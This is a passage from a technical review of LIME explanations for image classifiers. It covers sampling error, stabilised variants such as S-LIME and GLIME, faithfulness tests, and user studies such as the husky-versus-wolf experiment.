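The invented classifiers from earlier sections show what the error means in practice.

| Classifier | Residual spread σ | Score of a relevant segment | Error with 1,000 queries |
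|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle, three segments | 0.125 | 0.45 (head) | 0.008 |
| Shape detector, five segments | 0.159 | 0.0625 | 0.010 |
| Shape detector, ten segments | 0.031 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

The error for the ten-segment detector is the smallest in the table, but it is as large as the score. A random mask has a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing the whole shape, so in more than a third of runs the detector returns 1 only for the original photograph. Every segment then gets a score of roughly 0.002, whether or not it contains part of the shape.

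### When two segments swap places

Most users look at the ranking of the segments rather than their exact scores. The errors in two segments' scores are usually close to independent, so the error in the difference between the scores is √2 times the error in a single score, or 2√2σ/√n. The table gives the chance that a run puts two segments in the wrong order when σ is 0.2.

| True difference in score | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 16,000 queries |
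|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 0.02 | 13% | 1.3% | under 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Two runs rank the two segments differently more often than either run ranks them wrongly. With a difference of 0.01 between the segments and 1,000 queries, the two rankings differ in 41% of cases.

The default display, which outlines up to five segments with positive scores, is particularly sensitive to this noise. Suppose that 55 of a picture's 60 segments have a true score of zero. The highest estimated score among those 55 will typically be about 0.03 by chance. A segment whose true score is 0.02 may therefore be displaced by one that the classifier ignores.

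Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, used LIME to explain a mathematical function of five inputs, two of which had almost equal weights (5.2 and 5), so swaps between them were easy to recognise. They ran LIME 20 times with 1,000 queries per run and compared the highest-ranked inputs. The top three were the same in every run. The top four had to include one of the two near-equal inputs, and their average Jaccard index was 0.79, the value one would get if ten runs had picked one of those inputs and ten had picked the other.

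### Why the proven bound doesn't help

The error formula is an approximation for typical runs. Garreau and Mardaoui prove a guarantee that holds for any classifier with bounded outputs. For a classifier that returns probabilities, and for small values of ε, they show that the scores lie within a distance ε of their limit with a probability of at least 1 − η if

n ≥ 2²¹ × d⁷ × e^(4/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²

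The distance is the square root of the summed squared errors of all the scores, with the intercept included.

For 60 segments, the default kernel width ν = 0.25, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the bound is about 3 × 10⁴⁹ queries, although such a picture has only about 10¹⁸ different masks. Without the factor e^(4/ν²), the bound would still be about 5 × 10²¹. By contrast, the approximate formula with σ = 0.2 gives a combined error of about 0.1 after 1,000 queries.

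The bound is so large because the proof uses worst-case estimates at several steps. For example, it replaces the weights with the smallest possible weight, e^(−1/(2ν²)), or about 0.0003. Only an image with every segment hidden has that weight, while most of LIME's images have a weight near 0.5. The bound guarantees that the scores eventually settle, but a user can't use it to judge whether 1,000 queries are enough. It also greatly exaggerates how much the number of segments matters, because doubling d multiplies the bound by 128.

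### Drawing a wider range of masks

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) show in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* that half-hidden pictures can leave LIME with little variation to fit. They took a photograph that a network labelled "hyena" with a probability of 99.46%, divided it into 50, 100, 150 and 200 segments, and filled the hidden segments with mean colours. As the number of segments grew, the network's outputs covered a smaller range and the segments' scores became more alike.

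Their remedy is stratified sampling, which groups masks by the number of segments they show and draws evenly from each group. For every mask, their algorithm draws a number q between 0 and 1 and shows each segment with probability q. Images with 5 of 50 segments visible become as common as images with 25 or 45, as they are in the 2016 LIME paper.

On its own, this would change what the scores measure. Rashid and colleagues therefore multiply the weight of each image by

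(d + 1) × C(d, k) / 2ᵈ

where k is the number of visible segments and C(d, k) is the number of masks that show exactly k. This factor is how much more often coin flips would have produced such a mask. With 50 segments, it is 5.7 for an image with 25 visible and 0.0000001 for an image with 45 visible. The algorithm draws many nearly complete images, but the correction then almost removes them from the fit.

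With the correction, 1,000 stratified queries count as about 250 ordinary ones for 50 segments and about 125 for 200 segments, by the formula for unequal weights. If the residuals are equally large everywhere, the sampling error is therefore twice that of 1,000 ordinary queries for 50 segments and nearly three times for 200.

Rashid and colleagues nevertheless report clear improvements from stratified sampling. They divided each of 150 ImageNet photographs into 50, 100, 150 and 200 segments, and ran both methods ten times with 1,000 queries. Stratified sampling covered a much wider range of outputs, gave scores that varied more from segment to segment, and raised R² on average.

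These measures are weak evidence of stability because none of them compares scores from different runs. The range is wider because nearly complete images were drawn. Noise also makes scores vary more from segment to segment, and it raises R² when there are few effective queries per segment. With 200 segments, only about 140 of the 1,000 stratified masks show between 86 and 114 segments, and the correction leaves most of the weight on those masks. They are too few to determine 200 scores and an intercept, so images with almost no weight may determine the rest. Some of those images are nearly complete, which could explain why one region stands out more clearly in the new heatmaps. But the heatmaps would then no longer be better estimates of LIME's usual scores. Comparing the rankings from the ten runs would have tested this.

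### Testing whether the order will hold

S-LIME (Stabilized-LIME) keeps LIME's masks but chooses the number of queries automatically. It works with versions of LIME that add features to the surrogate model one at a time, as the Lasso path does. Each step adds the feature that correlates most strongly with the residuals. For images, the features would be segments.

Before adding a feature, S-LIME checks whether a new run would probably make the same choice. Let c₁ and c₂ be the two highest correlations and s² the variance of the difference between what one query contributes to each. The choice passes if

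c₁ − c₂ > Z × √(2s²/n)

where Z is 1.645 for a confidence level of 95%. The 2 is there because both the current run and the imagined new one contain noise. If the choice fails, S-LIME computes how many standard errors apart the two correlations are. Calling that number t, it raises the number of queries to

n × (Z/t)²

and starts again.

In the example with σ = 0.2 and 1,000 queries, a difference of 0.02 between two segments' estimated scores is about 0.79 standard errors, so S-LIME would need 1,000 × (1.645/0.79)², or about 4,300 queries. If the difference were 0.002, it would need more than 400,000. No number of queries is enough for an exact tie, so the user has to set a maximum. Once S-LIME reaches that maximum, it selects a segment without the test.

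Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on tables and time series but not on images. The two examples below are explanations of a random forest that classifies tumours from 30 measurements and a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 values in a patient's hospital record. Each figure is the average Jaccard index over 20 runs.

| Features compared | Tumours, LIME | Tumours, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
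|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| Top two | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| Top three | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Top four | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top five | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

The sepsis data is more like a finely divided photograph than the tumour data is, because it has hundreds of features, and LIME was very unstable on it. However, LIME made 1,000 queries per run, while S-LIME could make up to 10,000 for the tumours and 100,000 for sepsis. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain in stability LIME would achieve with the same number of queries. The clearest advantage of S-LIME's test is that it can stop early on easy images.

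S-LIME also compares only the top two candidates at each step. Zhou and colleagues describe a stricter version that compares the top candidate with all the others, but they left it out because they saw no loss in performance. That may not hold for photographs, where dozens of segments can have similar scores.

The default image package keeps every segment, so it has no sequence of choices to test. A user would first have to turn on step-by-step selection. Zhou and colleagues note that their approach would also work with other step-by-step selection methods, including those that add or remove one feature at a time.

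### GLIME: sampling by weight

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, blame LIME's instability on its weights. They argue that most perturbed images have a weight so close to zero that the ridge penalty dominates and pulls all scores towards zero. In their formula, an image with h hidden segments has the weight

exp(−h/width²)

where the width is 0.25 by default. Hiding one segment already lowers the weight to about 0.0000001. With 10 of 20 segments hidden, it is about 10⁻⁷⁰.

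The LIME package uses a different formula, which gives those two images weights of 0.995 and 0.50, so 0.25 means something different in each formula. The diagnosis is correct for the weights that Tan and colleagues describe, but it doesn't apply to the package's default.

The main remedy in the GLIME paper, GLIME-Binomial, draws masks in proportion to LIME's weights instead of weighting them afterwards. It shows each segment with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1/width²)). With unlimited queries and suitably scaled penalties, this gives the same scores as the weighted version, because drawing an image twice as often has the same effect as doubling its weight. The idea is sound because it avoids using queries on images that would have little weight.

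| Width | Chance that a segment is hidden | Average number hidden, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.000007 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 29 |

Unlike LIME, GLIME-Binomial is local at a width of 0.5, because it typically hides one segment out of 60. If each segment is hidden with probability p, the sampling error is σ/√(np(1 − p)), which is 7.5σ/√n for GLIME-Binomial at this width and 2σ/√n for LIME. With the same residual spread σ, GLIME-Binomial therefore needs 14 times as many queries to reach the same accuracy. The spread may well be smaller close to the original photograph, which would offset some of the increase.

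At a width of 0.25, the formula taken literally implies that more than 99% of runs with 1,000 queries would consist entirely of copies of the original photograph. These runs would agree perfectly but contain no information about any segment.

Tan and colleagues tested their methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, with ten random seeds each, and used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap of the 20 highest-scoring segments. At a width of 0.25, LIME's index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 queries, while the GLIME methods were stable after 200 to 400. They also report a near-zero R² for LIME at this width and higher values for GLIME. This is hard to reconcile with runs that never hide a segment, so the code may differ from the formula.

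The result for LIME probably doesn't describe the package's default settings either. Tan and colleagues mention that at a width of 5, most images with 40 segments have weights around 0.45, which matches their formula but not the package's. They also tested LIME without weights and found it more stable at small widths. With 60 segments, the package's weights are nearly constant, so the unweighted version is the closer match to the package. Lindl and colleagues, who used LIME's defaults, found an average rank correlation of 0.88 between runs for the ten highest-scoring segments.

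Tan and colleagues also prove bounds on the number of queries. Their bound for LIME contains a factor of 2^(8d), where d is the number of segments. Their bound for GLIME-Binomial has no such factor, and they take this as proof that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster. But both bounds give a sufficient number of queries, which may be more than necessary, so comparing them doesn't establish how the methods differ in practice. Garreau and Mardaoui's bound, which uses the package's weights and no ridge penalty, has no factor that grows exponentially with d.

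Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of hiding segments, so it needs no replacement pixels and avoids the problems described in the previous section. Its scores measure how the classifier reacts to small disturbances rather than to the removal of a segment. If the classifier is very confident, small disturbances may barely change its output, even in segments that the prediction depends on.

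### Adding prior knowledge, or removing chance

BayLIME, a Bayesian variant of LIME, combines the scores from the queries with a prior, an estimate the user supplies beforehand that might come from another explanation method. LIME's usual ridge penalty already works like a prior that every score is zero. BayLIME lets the user choose a different starting value and how strongly to trust it.

For one segment under coin-flip masks, combining a prior with LIME's estimate gives an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its squared uncertainty. With σ = 0.2 and 1,000 queries, LIME's uncertainty is 0.013. A prior with the same uncertainty gets half the weight, which halves the variation between runs. Reaching the same stability without a prior would take 4,000 queries. But if the prior is wrong by 0.1, every run is off by about 0.05 in the same direction, and comparing runs would not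 reveal the error.

DLIME groups the training data into clusters, finds the training examples nearest to the input and fits the surrogate model to them instead of to random perturbations. It therefore always gives the same explanation for the same data and settings.

DLIME works better for tables than for photographs. Every row of a table has the same columns, so similar patients all have an age and a blood pressure, but a segment of one photograph has no such counterpart in others. DLIME also needs the training data, which someone who can only query the classifier may not have. Zhou and colleagues note that a small dataset can give poor clusters and too few nearby examples, and Tan and colleagues warn that the resulting explanation may not be a good local approximation.

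### Measuring the spread directly

Visani and colleagues (2022) propose two indices that measure LIME's stability across repeated runs on the same input, without changing the method itself. One index measures how consistently the runs select the same features, and the other measures how closely their scores agree. Separate indices are useful because two runs may select the same five segments but give them quite different scores, or swap the fifth and sixth segments because of a tiny difference in score.

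Visani's group also proposed choosing the kernel width to balance stability against local fidelity. A narrower kernel concentrates the weight on fewer images. With the package's formula and 60 segments, reducing the width from 0.25 to 0.1 makes 1,000 queries only as informative as about 400, which raises the sampling error by roughly half. Zhou and colleagues point out that tuning the width does not improve stability at any given width.

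Averaging the scores from ten runs of 1,000 queries is almost as accurate as one run of 10,000, and the user can also estimate the error from the spread across the runs. If a segment's scores have a standard deviation of 0.013 across the runs, their average has a standard error of about 0.004. At 4 milliseconds per query, the ten runs take about 40 seconds in total. The user can then outline only the segments whose average scores are clearly above zero.

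Stable scores can still mislead. In the earlier example combining a five-segment shape detector with a sixth segment, LIME ranks the sixth first, although hiding any of the other five lowers the output nine times as much as hiding the sixth. The scores differ by about 0.044, with an error of about 0.013 at 1,000 queries, so more than 99% of runs give the same misleading ranking. Hiding the sixth segment in one query and one of the other five in a second query would reveal the problem.

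## Do the explanations describe the model correctly, and do they help people?

An explanation that is the same on every run can still be wrong, and a correct explanation may not help anyone. Explanations therefore need separate tests for faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the classifier does, plausible if it highlights what a person would consider relevant, and useful if someone with a task, such as deciding whether to deploy the classifier, does better with it than without it.

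For the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but responded to snow. A faithful explanation of its predictions outlines the snow. Outlining the wolf's face would look more sensible but would describe the classifier incorrectly.

### Why a sensible-looking explanation proves little

A program could ignore the classifier and outline the largest animal in every photograph, and people would still find its explanations of animal pictures very plausible. We can't distinguish this program from a faithful method by comparing explanations with what people consider relevant, unless we already know that the classifier relies on the same parts of an image as people do.

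*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, separates tests by where the reference answer comes from. A test measures plausibility if people marked the relevant region, and faithfulness if the way the data was generated leaves only one possible reason for a label. The review lists 69 works that used human annotation and 50 that used synthetic data. The comparison of LIME's top segment with hand-marked malaria parasites, described earlier, measures plausibility.

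*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which covers explanations computed from a network's internal activations, gives the same reason for not treating the outline of a bird as the right answer: the network may also use the background. Its test images therefore show circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. These scenes carry no information about the shape, so highlighting them is clearly a mistake. However, a network might recognise a square from one corner, and an explanation that outlined only that corner would be faithful but would match the reference poorly.

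A study of handwritten digits in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) shows how easily describing the model correctly gets confused with helping people. It compared LIME with BayesLIME, a version that also estimates how uncertain its scores are. It hid the parts of 15 digits that each method rated most important and asked 31 students and researchers to guess the digit. They guessed wrong 25.7% of the time with LIME's parts hidden and 30.7% with BayesLIME's. The paper concludes that BayesLIME's explanations are better and more reliable.

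But people made the guesses, so they show only that BayesLIME picked parts that people need slightly more. The classifier might read the digits differently. The reported p-value of 0.028 also doesn't fit the reported standard error of 0.003 for each rate, which would make the difference about 12 standard errors.

### Testing LIME with LIME's own tools

Insertion and deletion test faithfulness because they query the classifier while revealing or hiding segments in order of their scores. However, they alter the image in much the same way as LIME and Anchors do, so if hiding a segment has a misleading effect, it can distort both the explanation and the test.

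In the invented beagle example, the grass itself has no effect, but hiding it left an unnatural-looking gap that halved the probability of "beagle", so LIME gave the grass a score of 0.19. The table below compares the correct ranking with one that puts the grass ahead of the dog's body.

| Ranking | Deletion, hiding works cleanly | Deletion, gap in the grass halves the probability | Insertion, hiding works cleanly | Insertion, gap in the grass halves the probability |
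|---|---|---|---|---|
| head, body, grass | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| head, grass, body | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

A better ranking has a lower deletion score and a higher insertion score. When hiding works cleanly, the correct ranking scores better on both measures. With the unnatural gap, both rankings get the same deletion score, and the difference between their insertion scores shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. If the gap had a slightly larger effect, the wrong ranking would get the better deletion score.

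A good result on these measures shows that the ranking predicts how the classifier responds when segments are removed in this particular way, but it doesn't show that the same segments matter in an intact photograph. A user can make the test more independent of the explanation by using one replacement for removed segments, such as mean colours, to produce the explanation and another, such as inpainting, in the deletion test.

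R² has a related weakness. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that explanations can reproduce a model's outputs equally well and still give inconsistent accounts of its behaviour. Conversely, the two beagles showed that LIME's scores and R² can be identical for classifiers that follow different rules.

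### Planting the answer in advance

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by building a dataset in which the right explanation is known. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a study of training methods that use explanations, pastes items of clothing onto small photographs and adds a shortcut: a coloured patch, a type of background or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matches the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

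The network may not use a planted shortcut, so the design includes a second set of test images in which the shortcut is random. With ten classes and the 95% setting, a network that used only the shortcut would be right on about 95% of ordinary test images and about 10% of those with a random shortcut. A network that used only the clothing would do equally well on both sets. One can compare the two accuracies to find out what the network relies on, then check whether an explanation identifies the same thing. LIME and Anchors would fail this check for the tint, just as they cannot explain the sepia photograph.

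Ribeiro and colleagues ran a known-answer test of LIME in 2016, using text rather than images. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, and allowed each to use at most ten words per review. With 15,000 queries, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that the method can work when its units match the classifier's. A photograph, unlike text, has no ready-made units, so someone has to choose its segments.

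### Artificial birds

*FunnyBirds* (2023) applies the idea to images. It consists of computer-generated birds with five kinds of part (beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail), and the combination of parts determines the species. Because a program draws each bird, it can also draw the same bird without a wing, leaving no grey patch. The training images include incomplete birds, so the network has already learned to handle the missing parts in the test images.

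The test removes one part at a time and records how far the network's output for the species falls. It then compares the order of these drops with the order of the scores. It covers LIME, among other methods, on three networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16). LIME was about as good as integrated gradients at finding the relevant parts but poor at estimating how much each one mattered. Every method in the comparison was weak at ranking the parts correctly.

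Part of LIME's poor result may come from the choice of reference. The test uses leave-one-out values, whereas LIME averages over images with about half the segments hidden. Suppose a network recognises a species whenever at least three of the five parts are visible. Removing any one part from the complete bird changes nothing, so the test assigns every part a true importance of zero. With one segment per part and equal weights, LIME would give each part 6/16, or 0.375, the chance that exactly two of the other four are visible. Both values are correct, but they measure different things. *FunnyBirds* acknowledges that its reference treats each part as if it acted alone, which need not be true of the network.

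In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested six methods on the same birds, reduced to white silhouettes on a black background. They also measured a part's true importance by removing it. They ran LIME with quickshift segments and 1,500 queries, and replaced removed segments with black.

| Method | Overlap with true importance (higher is better) | AUC (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) |
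|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |

RISE is another method that hides random parts of an image, and DeepLIFT traces a network's output back through its layers. The overlap between two maps is the sum of the smaller value at each point, after each map is scaled to a total of 1. In the beagle example, the leave-one-out values of 0.7 and 0.6 become 0.54 and 0.46, and LIME's scores of 0.45 and 0.35 become 0.56 and 0.44, so the overlap is 0.54 + 0.44 = 0.98. AUC is roughly the chance that a relevant pixel has a higher score than one picked at random, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

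LIME ranks last on overlap and first on the other two measures. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, quickshift raises the AUC by separating the bird from the background, but LIME still gives the wrong importance to the parts of the bird.

The high AUC is even less impressive than this suggests. Background segments score about zero for any classifier, because the background and the replacement are both black. If a bird covers a tenth of the picture, a map that merely copies its silhouette has an AUC of about 0.95 without querying the classifier. The low overlap is also understandable, because a white silhouette has no colour edges inside it to help quickshift separate a wing from the body.

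Both tests suggest that, on simple artificial images, LIME tends to find the right area, but its scores are a poor guide to the relative importance of the parts within it. Neither test included Anchors. *FunnyBirds* would suit Anchors well because it lists which sets of parts are enough to identify each species, and an anchor is meant to be a set of parts that is enough for the model's prediction.

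### Do equally good models get the same explanation?

Researchers sometimes use explanations of a network to study people. If the network predicts how people judge a picture, a map of what it relies on might also show what people rely on. *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) tested whether this reasoning works.

The experiment used 1,367 AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated for authenticity (how real each picture looked). Six models each combined an unchanged pretrained network with a small network trained on top of it to predict the average rating. Each model had ten versions, with different random starting values and different training images. LIME divided every picture into up to 150 SLIC segments. For each of the 1,200 queries per explanation, it showed each segment with a probability of 0.7 and filled the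 hidden ones with the picture's mean colour.

| Network | Correlation with human ratings | The same, after removing image quality | R² of LIME's surrogate | Correlation between LIME maps of the ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.85 |
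| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

The ten versions of each network received similar LIME maps, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.88, partly because they share the same pretrained network. To compare different networks, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps for each network and correlated the averages. They describe the agreement between LIME maps as relatively low overall and highest between the two VGG networks. A second method, which covers small squares of the picture, gave correlations that were near zero on average and 0.35 for the VGG pair.

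Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this. If single maps correlate at 0.76 and each run drew its own masks, two independent averages of ten such maps should correlate at 10 × 0.76/(1 + 9 × 0.76), or about 0.97. The segmentation can't explain it either, because SLIC uses only the picture and produces the same segments for every network.

The disagreement doesn't show that LIME is wrong, because a faithful method should give different explanations for networks that work differently. The third column of the table suggests that the networks do use different information. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality were closely related, with a correlation of 0.84. Once the effect of quality is removed, the VGG networks predict nothing about authenticity, while the others still predict a little.

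The study undermines the idea that a network's map shows what people notice. DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins predict the ratings about equally well, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one network's map over the other's. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that such explanations are weak evidence about human judgement.

The modest R² values are a separate reason for caution, because they mean that the surrogate models miss around half of the variation in the networks' outputs. The true fit may be somewhat worse if R² was computed on the same masks used to fit the surrogates, since with 150 segments and 1,200 queries even pure noise would then give an R² of up to about 0.12.

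Re Depaolini and Hasson also combined all 60 models into one by averaging their predictions. LIME's surrogates fit this combined model better, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, but LIME's maps correlated only at about 0.5 to 0.6 with the maps from covering small squares. Re Depaolini and Hasson concluded that LIME was not an adequate substitute for covering squares, which is slower. Some disagreement is expected because the two methods hide different shapes and fill them with different colours, and it doesn't show which method describes the model more accurately.

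### The husky and the wolf

The best-known evidence that LIME helps people with images comes from an experiment with a classifier that labels photographs "wolf" or "husky". Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position. They therefore knew the right explanation from the classifier's behaviour before anyone looked at LIME's output.

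The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

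| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and students who had already mentioned snow became more certain of it. But the study had no control group. It should have included one that looked at the same ten photographs twice without explanations, because some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. The two mistakes make the pattern fairly easy to find, and 12 students had found it unaided.

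The fault was also planted, and LIME can display this kind of fault well. Snow fills whole segments, lies apart from the animal and needs no expertise to recognise. A shortcut such as a slight tint or a texture in the fur would be much harder to see in a set of outlined segments.

The students also never judged a good classifier. Their trust in the bad one fell, as it should have, but it would also have fallen if the explanations made people suspicious of every classifier. To tell whether explanations help people distrust only bad classifiers, researchers have to include a good one and count how often people wrongly reject it.

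The same paper reports larger user studies with better comparisons, all on text. In one, people recruited online saw explanations from two classifiers and chose the one they thought would work better in the real world. Each type of explanation was tested with 100 people. Most chose correctly, although the wrong classifier was more accurate on the standard test data. They did best with LIME, but also did well with a simple method that removes the most influential words one by one. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing any reasonable list of influential words.

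### Predicting what the model will do next

In the 2018 Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to predict the model's output on new inputs, which is a more demanding test. The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Two of the tasks used a model that answers questions about a photograph. Participants predicted the model's answers to 20 questions before seeing an explanation and 20 afterwards. They were told to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

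Half the students saw LIME explanations for the first photograph and anchors for the second, and the other half saw the reverse. Precision is the share of the students' predictions that were correct, and perceived coverage is the share of questions for which they made a prediction.

| | Precision | Perceived coverage | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph, no explanation | 61.5% | 39.8% | 18.7 |
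| First photograph, LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 |
| First photograph, anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 |
| Second photograph, no explanation | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.9 |
| Second photograph, LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 |
| Second photograph, anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying precision by coverage gives the approximate outcome for 20 questions on the first photograph. With LIME, a typical student made 8 right predictions and 6 wrong, and passed on 6 questions. With an anchor, there were 6 right, fewer than one wrong and nearly 14 passes. Without an explanation, there were 5 right, 3 wrong and 12 passes.

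LIME users thus made the most correct predictions, but also by far the most wrong ones. On the first photograph, LIME made people much more willing to predict without making them more accurate. People who saw Anchors explanations mainly learned when not to guess. Which is better depends on how harmful a mistake is. For a doctor relying on a diagnostic model, confident errors would be worse than declining to predict.

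With only about 13 students for each combination of photograph and method, the exact percentages are uncertain. Everyone first made the predictions without explanations, so practice may account for some of the time saved. The advantage of anchors in precision was less consistent in the tasks that used tables instead of photographs. After one explanation of a model that predicts reoffending, precision was 98.1% with LIME and 97.8% with anchors.

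Above all, these results concern explanations made of words from a question about an unchanged photograph, not image anchors. In one example from the paper, the anchor for "What animal is featured in this picture?" was the single word "What", because the model answered "dog" to almost any question that contained it. A person can immediately apply that rule to the next question, but an image anchor gives no comparable rule for the next photograph. A researcher could test image anchors similarly by showing people new perturbed copies of the same photograph and asking them to predict the label, but success at that might have little practical use.

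### Later studies with images

Several later studies asked people about LIME explanations of images, mostly to compare LIME with a proposed improvement. To evaluate GLIME, one such improvement, Tan and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how much explanations helped them understand a prediction. Participants rated LIME 2.96 for correct predictions and 2.33 for incorrect ones, and they rated GLIME 3.37 and 3.42. LIME's lower rating for incorrect predictions is discouraging because finding the cause of a mistake is one of the main reasons to want an explanation.

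However, ratings are opinions, which can be a poor guide to performance. In the *LIMETREE* pilot study, participants found LIME easier but did better with the tree. In the Anchors study, two of the 26 students said they would be more precise with LIME, but both had been more precise with anchors.

Hryniewska and colleagues asked 20 users of LIMEcraft whether editing the image made it easier to detect a model's weaknesses. The users disagreed, and those with more experience of AI and LIME rated the tool lower on this question. The study used five everyday pictures and recorded users' opinions of the tool, but did not measure how many weaknesses they found with or without it.

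Re Depaolini and Hasson cite a 2023 experiment by Boyd and colleagues that gave a clearer null result for a different kind of explanation. People had to tell real images from fake ones, and showing them heatmaps computed from a network's internal activations did not change their decisions. The result may not carry over to LIME, which outlines segments instead and works by querying the model. But it shows why a study needs to measure decisions as well as ratings, since seeing an explanation may not change what people decide.
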